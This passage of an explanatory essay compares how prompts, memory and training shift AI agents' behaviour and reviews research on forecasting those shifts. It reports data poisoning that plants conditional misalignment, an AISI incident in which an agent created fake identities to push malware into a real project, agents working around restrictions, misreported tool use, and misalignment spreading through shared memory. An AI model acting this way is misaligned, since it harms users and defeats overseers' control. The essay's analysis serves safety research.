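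The missing text can be any continuous part of the context, such as the purchasing agent's promise from step 3, with the rest left in place. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The attention layer produces (1, 0) without the promise and (1, 1) with it, so δ is (0, 1). The formula gives ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row. Adding this to W gives [[1, 0], [1, 1]], which turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). The rest of the block then receives the same numbers as it would with the promise, and produces the same output.

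Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the result on a ten-layer transformer that predicts numbers from examples of a linear relationship. The model's outputs with the context matched its outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million. When they fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the same examples, the model's error fell in a similar way, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

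*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the proof to every token position and every block, and to a block design closer to that of real language models. This version also needs a change to the network's biases, the numbers it adds after multiplying by the weights.

### Why the replacement doesn't last

The formula for ΔW contains a, which depends on the token the block is processing. Suppose that for another token, the attention layer produces (0, 1) without the promise and (1, 1) with it. The first ΔW leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so it gives the wrong answer. The correct ΔW for this token is [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

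Adding the two changes gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which works for both tokens. But a third token may produce (1, 1) without the promise and (1, 2) with it. The combined change turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) instead. No single matrix works for all three tokens, because its effect on (1, 1) is always the sum of its effects on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A model would therefore need a new set of weight changes for every token it writes, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to all of them. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tried to approximate a context with one fixed change, fitted to up to 100 sample inputs, and its errors on new inputs shrank as they used more samples. But they tested this on a single block that had learned linear relationships, which is very different from following a rule about second quotes.

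The proof also assumes little about the model. For any non-zero vector and any target vector, there is a rank-one matrix that turns the first into the second, so a suitable ΔW exists almost regardless of what the context does. It exists even for a model with random weights, which can't learn anything useful from its context. The evidence that reading resembles training therefore comes mainly from the comparison with fine-tuning, which used a small model and a simple task. Innocenti and Achour add that their own analysis covers only one step of token generation.

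### What a model infers from the same material

Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, then tested what they could infer from it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from context, which suggests that reading information and being trained on it are different processes.

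Fine-tuned models have a well-known difficulty with reversals. A model trained on the sentence "Acme's owner is Birch" may fail to say which company Birch owns, though it could easily answer if the sentence were in its context. Lampinen and Chaudhry found that fine-tuned models could sometimes handle reversals if the facts were part of a larger structure of knowledge. They also propose adding inferences that a model has drawn in context to the fine-tuning data, so that the fine-tuned model can use what it learned with some of the flexibility it has when the facts are in context.

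*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different result from a comparison using artificial languages. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new material of the same kind as the examples, and the two did equally well on material of a different kind. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens made up the language, even when the grammar was identical.

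These results are compatible because working out what a fact implies is a different task from recognising the patterns of a grammar. They suggest that a written rule may help the purchasing agent notice that splitting an order defeats the rule's purpose, while training on many purchases may make the agent more reliable with ordinary orders. The effect of a written rule may also depend more on wording than the effect of training does. Neither study tested rules of conduct, so these are only guesses.

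Both methods can also change a model's behaviour much more than the material seems to justify, which researchers call weird generalisation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) return to an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The 90 were written in an unusual format. When a later question used that format, the model sometimes said it was Hitler, and it gave harmful answers on other subjects.

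In preliminary experiments in 2026, other researchers put such facts in the context without fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B began to call itself Hitler after about six facts and did so almost every time after 15. Its answers to unrelated questions also became more harmful. On a set of 38 questions, its average score for acceptable conduct fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

But examples in context didn't reproduce every effect of fine-tuning. Three other datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, had no noticeable effect on the model's persona when placed in context, even with 90 examples. The models also often wrote that the user seemed to want them to play a role. The researchers suspect that a persona from context is usually role-play, while fine-tuning makes a model adopt it more fully. If so, similar answers could come from different processes.

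### How long each change lasts

The purchasing agent's promise can lose influence as other text accumulates in the context, but a long conversation is less likely to weaken the effect of training.

Developers also undo the two kinds of change differently. They can cancel the direct effect of a promise by deleting it from the context. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights undoes training just as exactly, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since. The usual alternative is to train the model further and hope the new training overrides the old.

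Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy. They produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The rate for the original model was zero.

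People can also try to counteract training by adding text to the context. In the 2026 persona experiments, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler and then gave it examples of an assistant answering as an ordinary AI. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. If the persona had come from facts in the context instead, deleting those facts would have removed it completely.

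### Who can make the change and whom it affects

Anyone whose text the purchasing agent reads can change its context, including the manager, a supplier who sends an e-mail and another agent that edits a shared file. Changing the weights requires access to them, or to a service that fine-tunes a model for customers. Such services let far more people train models than just the developer's staff. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's interface.

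The two changes usually differ in how many people they affect. The promise at step 3 affects one company during one task. If the developer trained the standard model to insist on a second quote, every customer's agent would be more likely to do so, including an agent buying a part that only one company makes. A customer who fine-tunes a private copy affects only the people who use that copy, but still affects all their conversations with it.

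People can also read a context, which they can't do with billions of weights. The manager can find the sentence about second quotes and see what it requires. But reading a context doesn't always reveal its effect. Someone who checked the facts about Hitler one at a time would find a birthplace, a favourite composer and some daily habits, with nothing to suggest that the model might soon give worse advice. They could still remove the facts and see what changed. To find the effects of training, people usually have to test the model's behaviour, and they may not know which situations to test.

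### Trained misconduct that depends on the context

A change made by training may appear only when certain text is present. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other dish was safe. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

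The researchers call this conditional misalignment. They found it again after training a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and after training one on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The table compares ordinary questions with the same questions in a prompt that resembled the training data.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling the training data |
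|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the first four rows, the resemblance was only in format, since the prompt told the model to fill in a template for a Python string. In the last row, the prompt said that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely responded to this teaching prompt, so the effect doesn't appear in every model.

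A common way to prevent emergent misalignment can create similar cues. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user wanted. The model should then be less likely to learn the behaviour as its own. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the Hitler data, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, models trained with it almost never said they were Hitler, while models trained without it said so 31% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, the models trained with it said so nearly every time.

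An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. The models seem to have responded partly to the words the two instructions shared, regardless of what the instructions meant. But results varied widely between training runs, and the problem was much smaller with a different inoculation prompt.

A change that can be reversed by deleting text may still depend on training. Deleting the word "fishing" might stop the misconduct, but the word caused it only because of earlier training. To find out what training contributed, an experimenter has to give the same text to a model without that training. Dubiński and colleagues did this in several experiments. In one, a model that had undergone inoculated training on insecure code gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", but the original GPT-4.1 and a version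 trained on secure code did not.

Context alone can produce a similar conditional pattern. In the persona experiments, researchers mixed facts about Hitler with answers from an ordinary AI and put special tags around the facts. Llama then adopted the persona mainly when a new question had the same tags. When the researchers tagged the ordinary answers instead, the pattern reversed. So a behaviour that needs a cue could have come from either context or training.

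An agent's own record might also act as a cue. If the purchasing agent's training included dishonest buyers who split their orders, its own split order at step 40 could bring out other dishonest behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues placed their cues in system prompts and user messages, so they didn't test this. An experimenter could give the same split order to models with and without such training and compare how they behave afterwards.

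### Turning a prompt into weights

People can deliberately move an instruction from context into weights. A method from 2024, known as prompt baking, trains a model without a prompt to behave as the original model does with it. If θ stands for the original weights, u for the prompt and θᵤ for the new weights, training tries to make these two probability distributions as similar as possible:

P_θ(· | u) ≈ P_θᵤ(·)

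The left side is the original model's distribution over texts after it has read the prompt, and the right side is the new model's distribution with no prompt. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. The result is one lasting change that has to work for many inputs, so it is usually an approximation, unlike Dherin and colleagues' exact replacement.

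In tests, baking a prompt into a model's weights could give the model a persona or teach it recent news. It also made the model less likely to stop following instructions over a long conversation. Stopping the training early produced a weaker effect, so developers could adjust its strength. Giving a baked model the same prompt again often improved its performance further, which suggests that the changed weights and the prompt can reinforce each other.

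Suppose a developer bakes the purchasing agent's promise into its weights. The agent may now get second quotes in every conversation, but the manager can no longer find the rule in the context or cancel it by deleting text. She could still tell the agent that one quote is enough, since a baked model continues to respond to prompts.

Baking also makes it harder to say who committed to what. At step 3, the agent wrote the sentence and could later read it as its own. After baking, it may follow the same rule with no record of having promised to, and with nothing in its context that meets the definition of a commitment.

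### Commitments that outlast a conversation

A promise can also persist without training if a memory file or summary carries it into a later context. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this could gradually change how an agent acts on its values. He describes three kinds of memory: summaries the agent writes of its current task, text it stores and retrieves when relevant, and fine-tuning by its operator on what it has learned. The first two work through context, while fine-tuning changes the weights.

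Herd argues that new beliefs affect how an agent pursues its existing goals. He compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. An agent might value being helpful and honest to people, conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion. It would then apply the same values to many more cases. Because agents need memory to learn useful things about their work, Herd thinks it would be difficult to block only the beliefs that in practice alter their values.

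The purchasing agent's belief might be ordinary. After several successful orders, the agent could save a note that its usual supplier is reliable and that second quotes waste time. The company's instruction to buy carefully would still be there next month, but the agent might interpret it differently. If several agents shared the memory file, the note would affect all of them, somewhat as training would, but without changing any weights, and the manager could still read and delete it.

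Herd gives little evidence that such changes happen in practice. He mentions chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but says he hasn't studied these claims closely. His essay is more useful for describing how such changes could happen, and he suggests testing this in simulated environments.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026. The institute ran a set of cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

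In the worst sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It apparently believed, wrongly, that the project was part of its challenge, according to a diagram from the institute's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The agent created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent used one of those identities to defend it.

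An agent's unsanctioned goals persisted through several compactions during the incident, and the summaries may have carried mistaken assumptions into each new context. A summary can make an assumption harder to question if it includes the conclusion without the weak evidence behind it. For example, if the agent first writes that a project "may be connected" to its task and the summary omits "may", the agent later reasons from a stronger claim.

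Agents also passed work to one another through text. Willison describes how the next agent received a fake message that the malicious change was approved and waiting to be merged. UK AISI found that later agents discovered and used instructions and accounts that an earlier agent had left. These later agents had not made the earlier agent's plans, but they could take them up from what they read.

The incident doesn't establish that the summaries kept the behaviour going. The original challenge remained unsolved, so the agent still had a reason to look for other routes. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led it to believe there was no legitimate solution. The institute had deliberately provided internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. To test the role of compaction, researchers could restart the agent from a summary that repeats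 the mistaken assumption and from one that corrects it.

### Weights that change during use

A system could also continue to train after release, which researchers call continual learning. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed to video models with small internal networks that learn while the model runs. If such a network returned to its starting weights after each video, what it learned would be as temporary as a change in context, even though its weights had changed.

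If the purchasing agent were instead rewarded for completing orders quickly, and its weights changed a little after each one, it might learn to skip second quotes to save time. The habit would remain after the conversation ended, and it could spread to other companies if their agents shared the updates. The developer would not have chosen the examples that taught it. A supplier who set short deadlines could influence the agent's training without access to its weights.

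It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a product works this way. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations in 2025, some people wondered whether the company was fine-tuning a model for each user. In the discussion of Herd's essay, one commenter said a separate model for each user would be expensive, because the company could no longer send each request to any free machine. Another said ChatGPT seemed to recall a fact from an earlier conversation either fully or not at all. Retrieving stored text would produce this pattern, but fine-tuning would probably leave vaguer traces of many conversations.

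Developers could limit the risks of continual learning by storing what an agent learns as text, keeping its weights close to a tested version, or adding more training in good conduct as it learns. To find out where a new habit is stored, they could give the purchasing agent the same order using its current weights and its original weights, with and without its accumulated memory. If the agent skips the second quote only when the memory is present, whichever weights it uses, the habit probably comes from the text. If it skips the quote only with the current weights, even without the memory, the updates have changed the model itself. If it skips the quote only when it has both the current weights and the memory, deleting the memory would stop the behaviour for now, but a similar note could bring it back because the weights would still be changed.

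## Whether overseers can anticipate the shifts

Running the purchasing agent with old and new weights, with and without its memory, can show where an existing habit is stored. The people responsible for the agent would rather know about the habit before it does any harm. The developer may want to predict how often, on average, its customers' agents will skip the second quote. The company's manager cares more about whether a particular record, such as one containing a promise or a split order, will make her agent more careful or less. Either might want to know when an agent that usually got the second quote will start usually skipping it.

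Knowing one of these doesn't reveal the others. If agents skip 5% of second quotes on average, every agent may be skipping one in twenty, or most may never skip while a few always do because something in a long task changed their behaviour. Only a company with one of those few agents would gain much by restarting it.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent how often it would skip a second quote under a deadline. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such forecasts on nine models from six labs, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation covered many situations. In the evaluation of abandoned answers, each situation was an academic subject, and they measured how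 often the model gave way on questions about it.

They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. A score of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and a score of 0 would mean the predictions didn't help identify which situations were riskier.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | +0.04 |
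| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
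| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. When a model was shown the exact questions, its answers about itself matched its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they matched other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with little knowledge of how the model itself differs from it.

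This failure matters more where models behave differently from one another. In a test of academic ability, they behaved much alike, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. In tests of whether agents follow a company's policy, the figure was as high as 97%, so self-knowledge could have helped a model far more in forecasting its own behavior. Forecasts were poor there too, but the models saw only the opening of each task, and they may have failed because it is hard for anyone to foresee how a long interaction will unfold.

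Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, also lowered its estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. The purchasing agent's manager would therefore do better to ask how often a capable agent would skip the quote. Better still, she could look up how similar models behaved in tests. The results also suggest that at step 60 she should show the agent's record to a different model rather than to the agent itself.

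The most advanced models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the estimate was too uncertain to exclude a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed how the models behaved, so the predictions partly described their behaviour before fine-tuning.

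Models' predictions of their own behaviour therefore underestimate the average rate of harmful behaviour and only weakly indicate which situations raise it. The study did not ask models to predict a turning point. Declarations of good intentions are even less useful, since every model Kang and colleagues questioned stated a strong commitment to the rules, even in runs where it later broke them.

### Fitting a curve

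An overseer can instead measure how behaviour changes as material accumulates in the context and fit a curve to the results. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive such a curve by treating the context as evidence. They suppose that a model starts with some belief that a certain kind of behaviour is called for, and updates this belief as it reads examples. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after reading equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the examples are if that behaviour is called for than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

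log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, N is the number of examples and γ scales their effect. If every example added the same amount, α would be zero and the log-odds would rise in a straight line. Previous research found that later examples add less than early ones, which corresponds to an α between 0 and 1.

The last term represents the effect of activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The strength of the steering is m, and a is its effect per unit. Most people who deploy a model can't steer it this way, so for them m is zero.

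The turning point comes where the log-odds reach zero. Without steering, this happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by asking models whether they would make various statements. The context contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as one character, such as a psychopath or someone who thinks life has no meaning. These exchanges resemble the planted answers in other experiments on commitments, except that they all fit the same character.

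The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual probabilities, and its predicted turning points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size. The formula also worked for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which took on the characters after only a few examples.

The researchers tested these predictions on steering strengths they had left out when fitting the curve, but they didn't leave out any context lengths. The fit used contexts on both sides of the turning point, so the high correlations don't show that anyone could test a model on short contexts and predict where its behavior will turn in long ones. The researchers also fitted the curve to averages over 100 random selections of examples, and the turning point in a single context may come earlier or later than the average.

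### Why a short test misses the turn

Suppose the purchasing agent's log-odds of skipping a second quote are −6 + √N, where N is the number of earlier orders in its context for which it skipped the second quote. In the formula, b is −6, γ is 1 and α is one half.

| Earlier skips, N (invented case) | Log-odds | Chance of skipping the next quote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% |
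| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% |

Each additional skip in the agent's context adds less to the log-odds of another, but most of the increase in probability comes late. The first four skips raise the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while going from 25 to 49 raises it by 46 points. A developer who tests the agent 50 times with four skips in its context has a 40% chance of seeing no further skips.

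Running many more short tests may not solve the problem. Even if the developer knew that the log-odds were exactly −5 after one skip and −4 after four, at least three curves from the same family would pass through both points.

| Curve (invented) | Chance of skipping at N = 0 | Chance at N = 16 | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.33 + N/3 | 0.48% | 50% | 16 skips |
| −6 + √N | 0.25% | 12% | 36 skips |
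| −7.41 + 2.41 × N^¼ | 0.06% | 7% | 89 skips |

Separating the first two curves would take thousands of runs at N = 0, but probably only a few dozen at N = 16. The developer therefore needs some long tests, even if most customers' tasks are short. Bigelow and colleagues partly avoided the need for many runs by reading the probabilities of Yes and No directly from the model, so they could measure a rare answer without waiting for it to occur. That method doesn't work for an agent that reasons at length before it places an order, because no single token gives the probability of the order.

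A short test can also miss the value of a commitment. If a promise lowered the log-odds of another skip by 1.5 at every N, much as steering shifted them by a constant amount, it would move the agent's turning point from 36 earlier skips to about 56. But at N = 4 it would cut the chance of another skip only from 1.8% to 0.4%, and someone who tested the agent at that point would probably conclude that the promise did nothing. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test promises, so a real one might also change the slope of the curve.

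A fitted curve can give both the direction of a shift and its turning point, but only for a behaviour the overseer has already thought of and measured over a wide enough range. The direction has to come from the data, because in many of the models Armstrong tested, an earlier Yes made a later Yes less likely, which would make γ negative. A real purchasing record also mixes orders where the agent skipped the quote with orders where it didn't, and this form of the formula has no term for counterexamples.

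To get an average rate from the curve, the developer must know how often each N occurs in use. If 95% of orders come when N is 4 and 5% when it is 49, agents skip 5.4% of second quotes, and about two thirds of those skips come from the orders where N is 49.

### Replaying realistic use

Instead of guessing which contexts a new model will encounter, a developer can reuse contexts that have already occurred. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misconduct. The researchers use the share of replies that show misconduct as their forecast for the new model, and compare it with the real rate after release.

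They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies were off by up to a factor of five, the real rate would be between 2 and 50.

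Overall, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming it would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replaying gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

Across the releases, replaying correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where it changed by that much. A developer can use this method to predict whether a new model will deceive users more often than the old one, but the purchasing agent's manager wants to know which records will push an agent towards deception. The developer could investigate that by sorting the replayed conversations by content.

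The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums and then acts as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. No category's rate differed between the two sets by more than a factor of about 2.5.

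That comparison is also evidence about commitments. GPT-5.4 continued conversations in which GPT-5.2's answers were presented as its own, and this changed its average behavior only moderately. Menon and colleagues found much larger effects when models continued from the record of a drifting stock-trading agent. The two results are compatible, because few ordinary chats contain a long record of misconduct.

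With replayed conversations, a model is also less likely than in a constructed test to behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge where conversations came from, it classed at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

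Researchers outside OpenAI can make similar but less accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### How well replaying covers long agent runs

The main forecasts cover only one new reply in a ChatGPT conversation and exclude OpenAI's coding agent. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in early experiments, but a model has fewer chances to build on its own mistakes in a chat than in a long task.

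Suppose the previous purchasing agent never skipped a quote. Every record the developer replays will then have N = 0, and at N = 0 the new agent skips only 0.2% of the time. In use, the new agent would write its own record, and each skip would make the next one slightly more likely. The developer can't see this increase in the replay, because every step in the context before the last one comes from the old agent, which never skipped.

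Williams and colleagues tested replaying on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own staff used the coding agent. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. They couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another model simulated each tool's output. This second model could use the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. A judge comparing real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would give. When the simulating model lacked those resources, the figure was 11.6%.

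This kind of realism doesn't guarantee a good forecast. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs, its rates of misconduct were similar to the real ones, but that is an easier test than forecasting how a new model will behave. The original run also helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is when an overseer most needs the forecast.

Replaying conversations also tends to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. So replaying can estimate the average rate of fairly common misconduct, but it doesn't identify the point at which an agent's behavior shifts, and it is still mostly untested on long runs.

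### Forecasting from activations and reasoning

Fitting curves and replaying conversations both describe many runs, but the manager wants to know about one agent with one record. Some researchers have tried to forecast a model's behaviour from what happens inside a single run.

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained a second network to predict a model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates while reading. The network takes the activations produced by a prompt and predicts the average activations of the answer before the model starts writing it. They used 500,000 prompts and sampled four answers to each from Qwen3.5-9B. Some versions of the network also predict how much the answers will vary.

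The researchers then looked for signs of bad behaviour, such as deception, in the predicted activations. This worked better than looking for them in the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. A provider could use this method to estimate the chance that the next answer will be deceptive in a given context. It could also run the forecast on the purchasing agent's context with and without the promise, which would take little compute, to estimate the direction in which the promise shifts the agent's behaviour. He and Jiralerspong have not tried this comparison, and they forecast only one answer ahead, leaving longer interactions to future work.

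In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) train two copies of a model to make predictions from the reasoning it writes. The first reads one finished piece of reasoning and predicts how likely the model is to give the same answer again. The second predicts how much less likely that answer would be without a given part of the prompt. To get the correct values for training, they ran the original model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version.

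The trained copies predicted the model's future answers better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had only read the same reasoning as text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. This suggests that reasoning contains information about a model's future answers that an ordinary reader misses. So a manager who finds no mention of the promise in the agent's reasoning can't be sure that the promise had no influence.

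Estimating the effect of removing a sentence is close to estimating the effect of the promise at step 3. But Levy and colleagues worked with two small models on standalone questions in mathematics, logic and fact-checking. The forecast also comes only after the model has reasoned and answered. For a purchasing agent, that might still be early enough to stop the order, but the manager could not use it at step 3 to predict what the agent would do at step 60.

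He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, do look several turns ahead. They asked older models a question and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times. From the first answers and changes, they estimated the chance p that a model abandons a correct answer in one turn and the chance q that it corrects a wrong one. If accuracy is A at one turn, it should be

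A(1 − p) + (1 − A)q

at the next. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Repeated often enough, it settles at q/(p + q). A model that abandons 10% of its correct answers each turn and corrects 5% of its wrong ones ends up at 33%, wherever it starts.

When the models were told "Think again", the predicted accuracy after ten turns was within 0.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and within 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The long-run predictions are less certain. When Gemini was asked "Are you sure?", the formula predicted that its accuracy on mathematics questions would eventually settle at 26%. Its accuracy started at 41% and stayed at or above 36% during the experiment, which was too short to test that prediction.

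The formula also assumes that a model is equally likely to abandon an answer whether it has stated it once or nine times. This rules out the effect an overseer of commitments would look for, which is that repeating an answer makes a model hold to it more firmly. If that happened, p would fall from turn to turn, and the settled value would be wrong. The formula gives an average rate over many questions but doesn't predict when a model will change its answer to a particular one.

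He and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether Gemma 3 4B was about to change its answer. Under "Think again", the probe's score rose to about 0.89, where 0.5 is uninformative. The probe did worst under "You are wrong", the strongest pressure and the one where a manager would most want a warning. Its score there never rose above 0.58.

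### When misconduct spreads between agents

All these methods treat each conversation as separate, but agents can read what other agents have written, so one agent's shift can change the contexts of many others. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that companies overlook this in their risk reports, which set out a model's dangers and why the company considers them acceptable. According to the post, companies commonly test a model's motives before deployment and then assume the results represent its motives throughout deployment.

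A model that starts with largely good motives could still adopt a harmful goal in a rare situation that testers might never create, such as an unusually ambitious task. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit other agents to it, and could do so through shared code, memory files or the instructions those agents receive. A more capable agent might tamper with the servers that run the model. Misconduct could also spread without any plan, because agents continue what they find in their context. Redwood Research gives the example of xAI's Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as its earlier posts fed into later ones.

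When agents share memory, a problem that rarely starts can still reach many of them. Suppose one purchasing agent in 10,000 writes in its notes that second quotes are a waste of time. A test of 1,000 agents has only about a 10% chance of finding such a note. If 10,000 agents then go to work with a shared memory file, there is a 63% chance that at least one writes the note, and all of them can read it. Even an accurate measure of how often agents start the problem is therefore a poor guide to how many end up with it.

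Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for a model to start working against its overseers consistently in the near future. It contrasts this with deceptive alignment, in which a model needs considerable skill to hide bad motives during training and testing. A model that develops the goal later has nothing to hide at that stage. Redwood still thinks current models are quite unlikely to work against their overseers consistently, because they are not reliable or stealthy enough and plan poorly over long periods.

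Redwood Research found a discussion of this kind of spread only in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos, and not in the documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. Newer models have since followed those four. Anthropic was reassured mainly because it judged that Mythos couldn't carry out a long, hidden plan without someone noticing fairly soon. Redwood largely agrees, but expects this reason to stop holding as models improve. It also complains that the report's later sections, which assess the overall risk, never return to the subject.

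One reply is that earlier deployments went without any such spread, so a slightly more capable model in a similar setting should too. Williams and colleagues' results give this some support, since predictions that assumed no change were hard to improve on for familiar kinds of misconduct. But that assumption could not have predicted calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Redwood Research adds that new abilities are what would make spread possible, so its absence in weaker models is poor evidence that it won't happen in stronger ones. Similarly, on the invented curve, an agent's good conduct after four skips is almost no guide to its conduct after 49.

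The other reply is that an agent whose motives shift by accident doesn't choose when the shift happens, so its attempts to spread the new goal should be scattered, and overseers would catch some clumsy ones early. Redwood Research answers that an agent without a good opportunity may not try, which would concentrate the attempts where they can succeed. It concedes that an agent whose goal ends with its current task might take more risks, since it can't wait for a better chance.

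The argument is mostly about what could happen, and the Grok case is very different from a hidden plan. But at least one of the proposed channels is real, since later agents in UK AISI's incident used instructions that an earlier agent had left. Redwood Research wants companies to treat spread as a separate risk and to say how stable they expect a model's motives to be over a whole deployment.

### Conduct that OpenAI's tests missed

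OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure in a model that can work alone for very long periods. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, which staff saw when they used the model internally. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence was clearly something nobody would have approved.

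A persistent model may have had the same tendency from the start, without any shift during the task, and short tests may have been too brief to reveal it. But OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model behaved acceptably for longer. This forgetting is closer to the purchasing agent's problem, where the agent must still follow a rule from step 3 when it reaches step 60.

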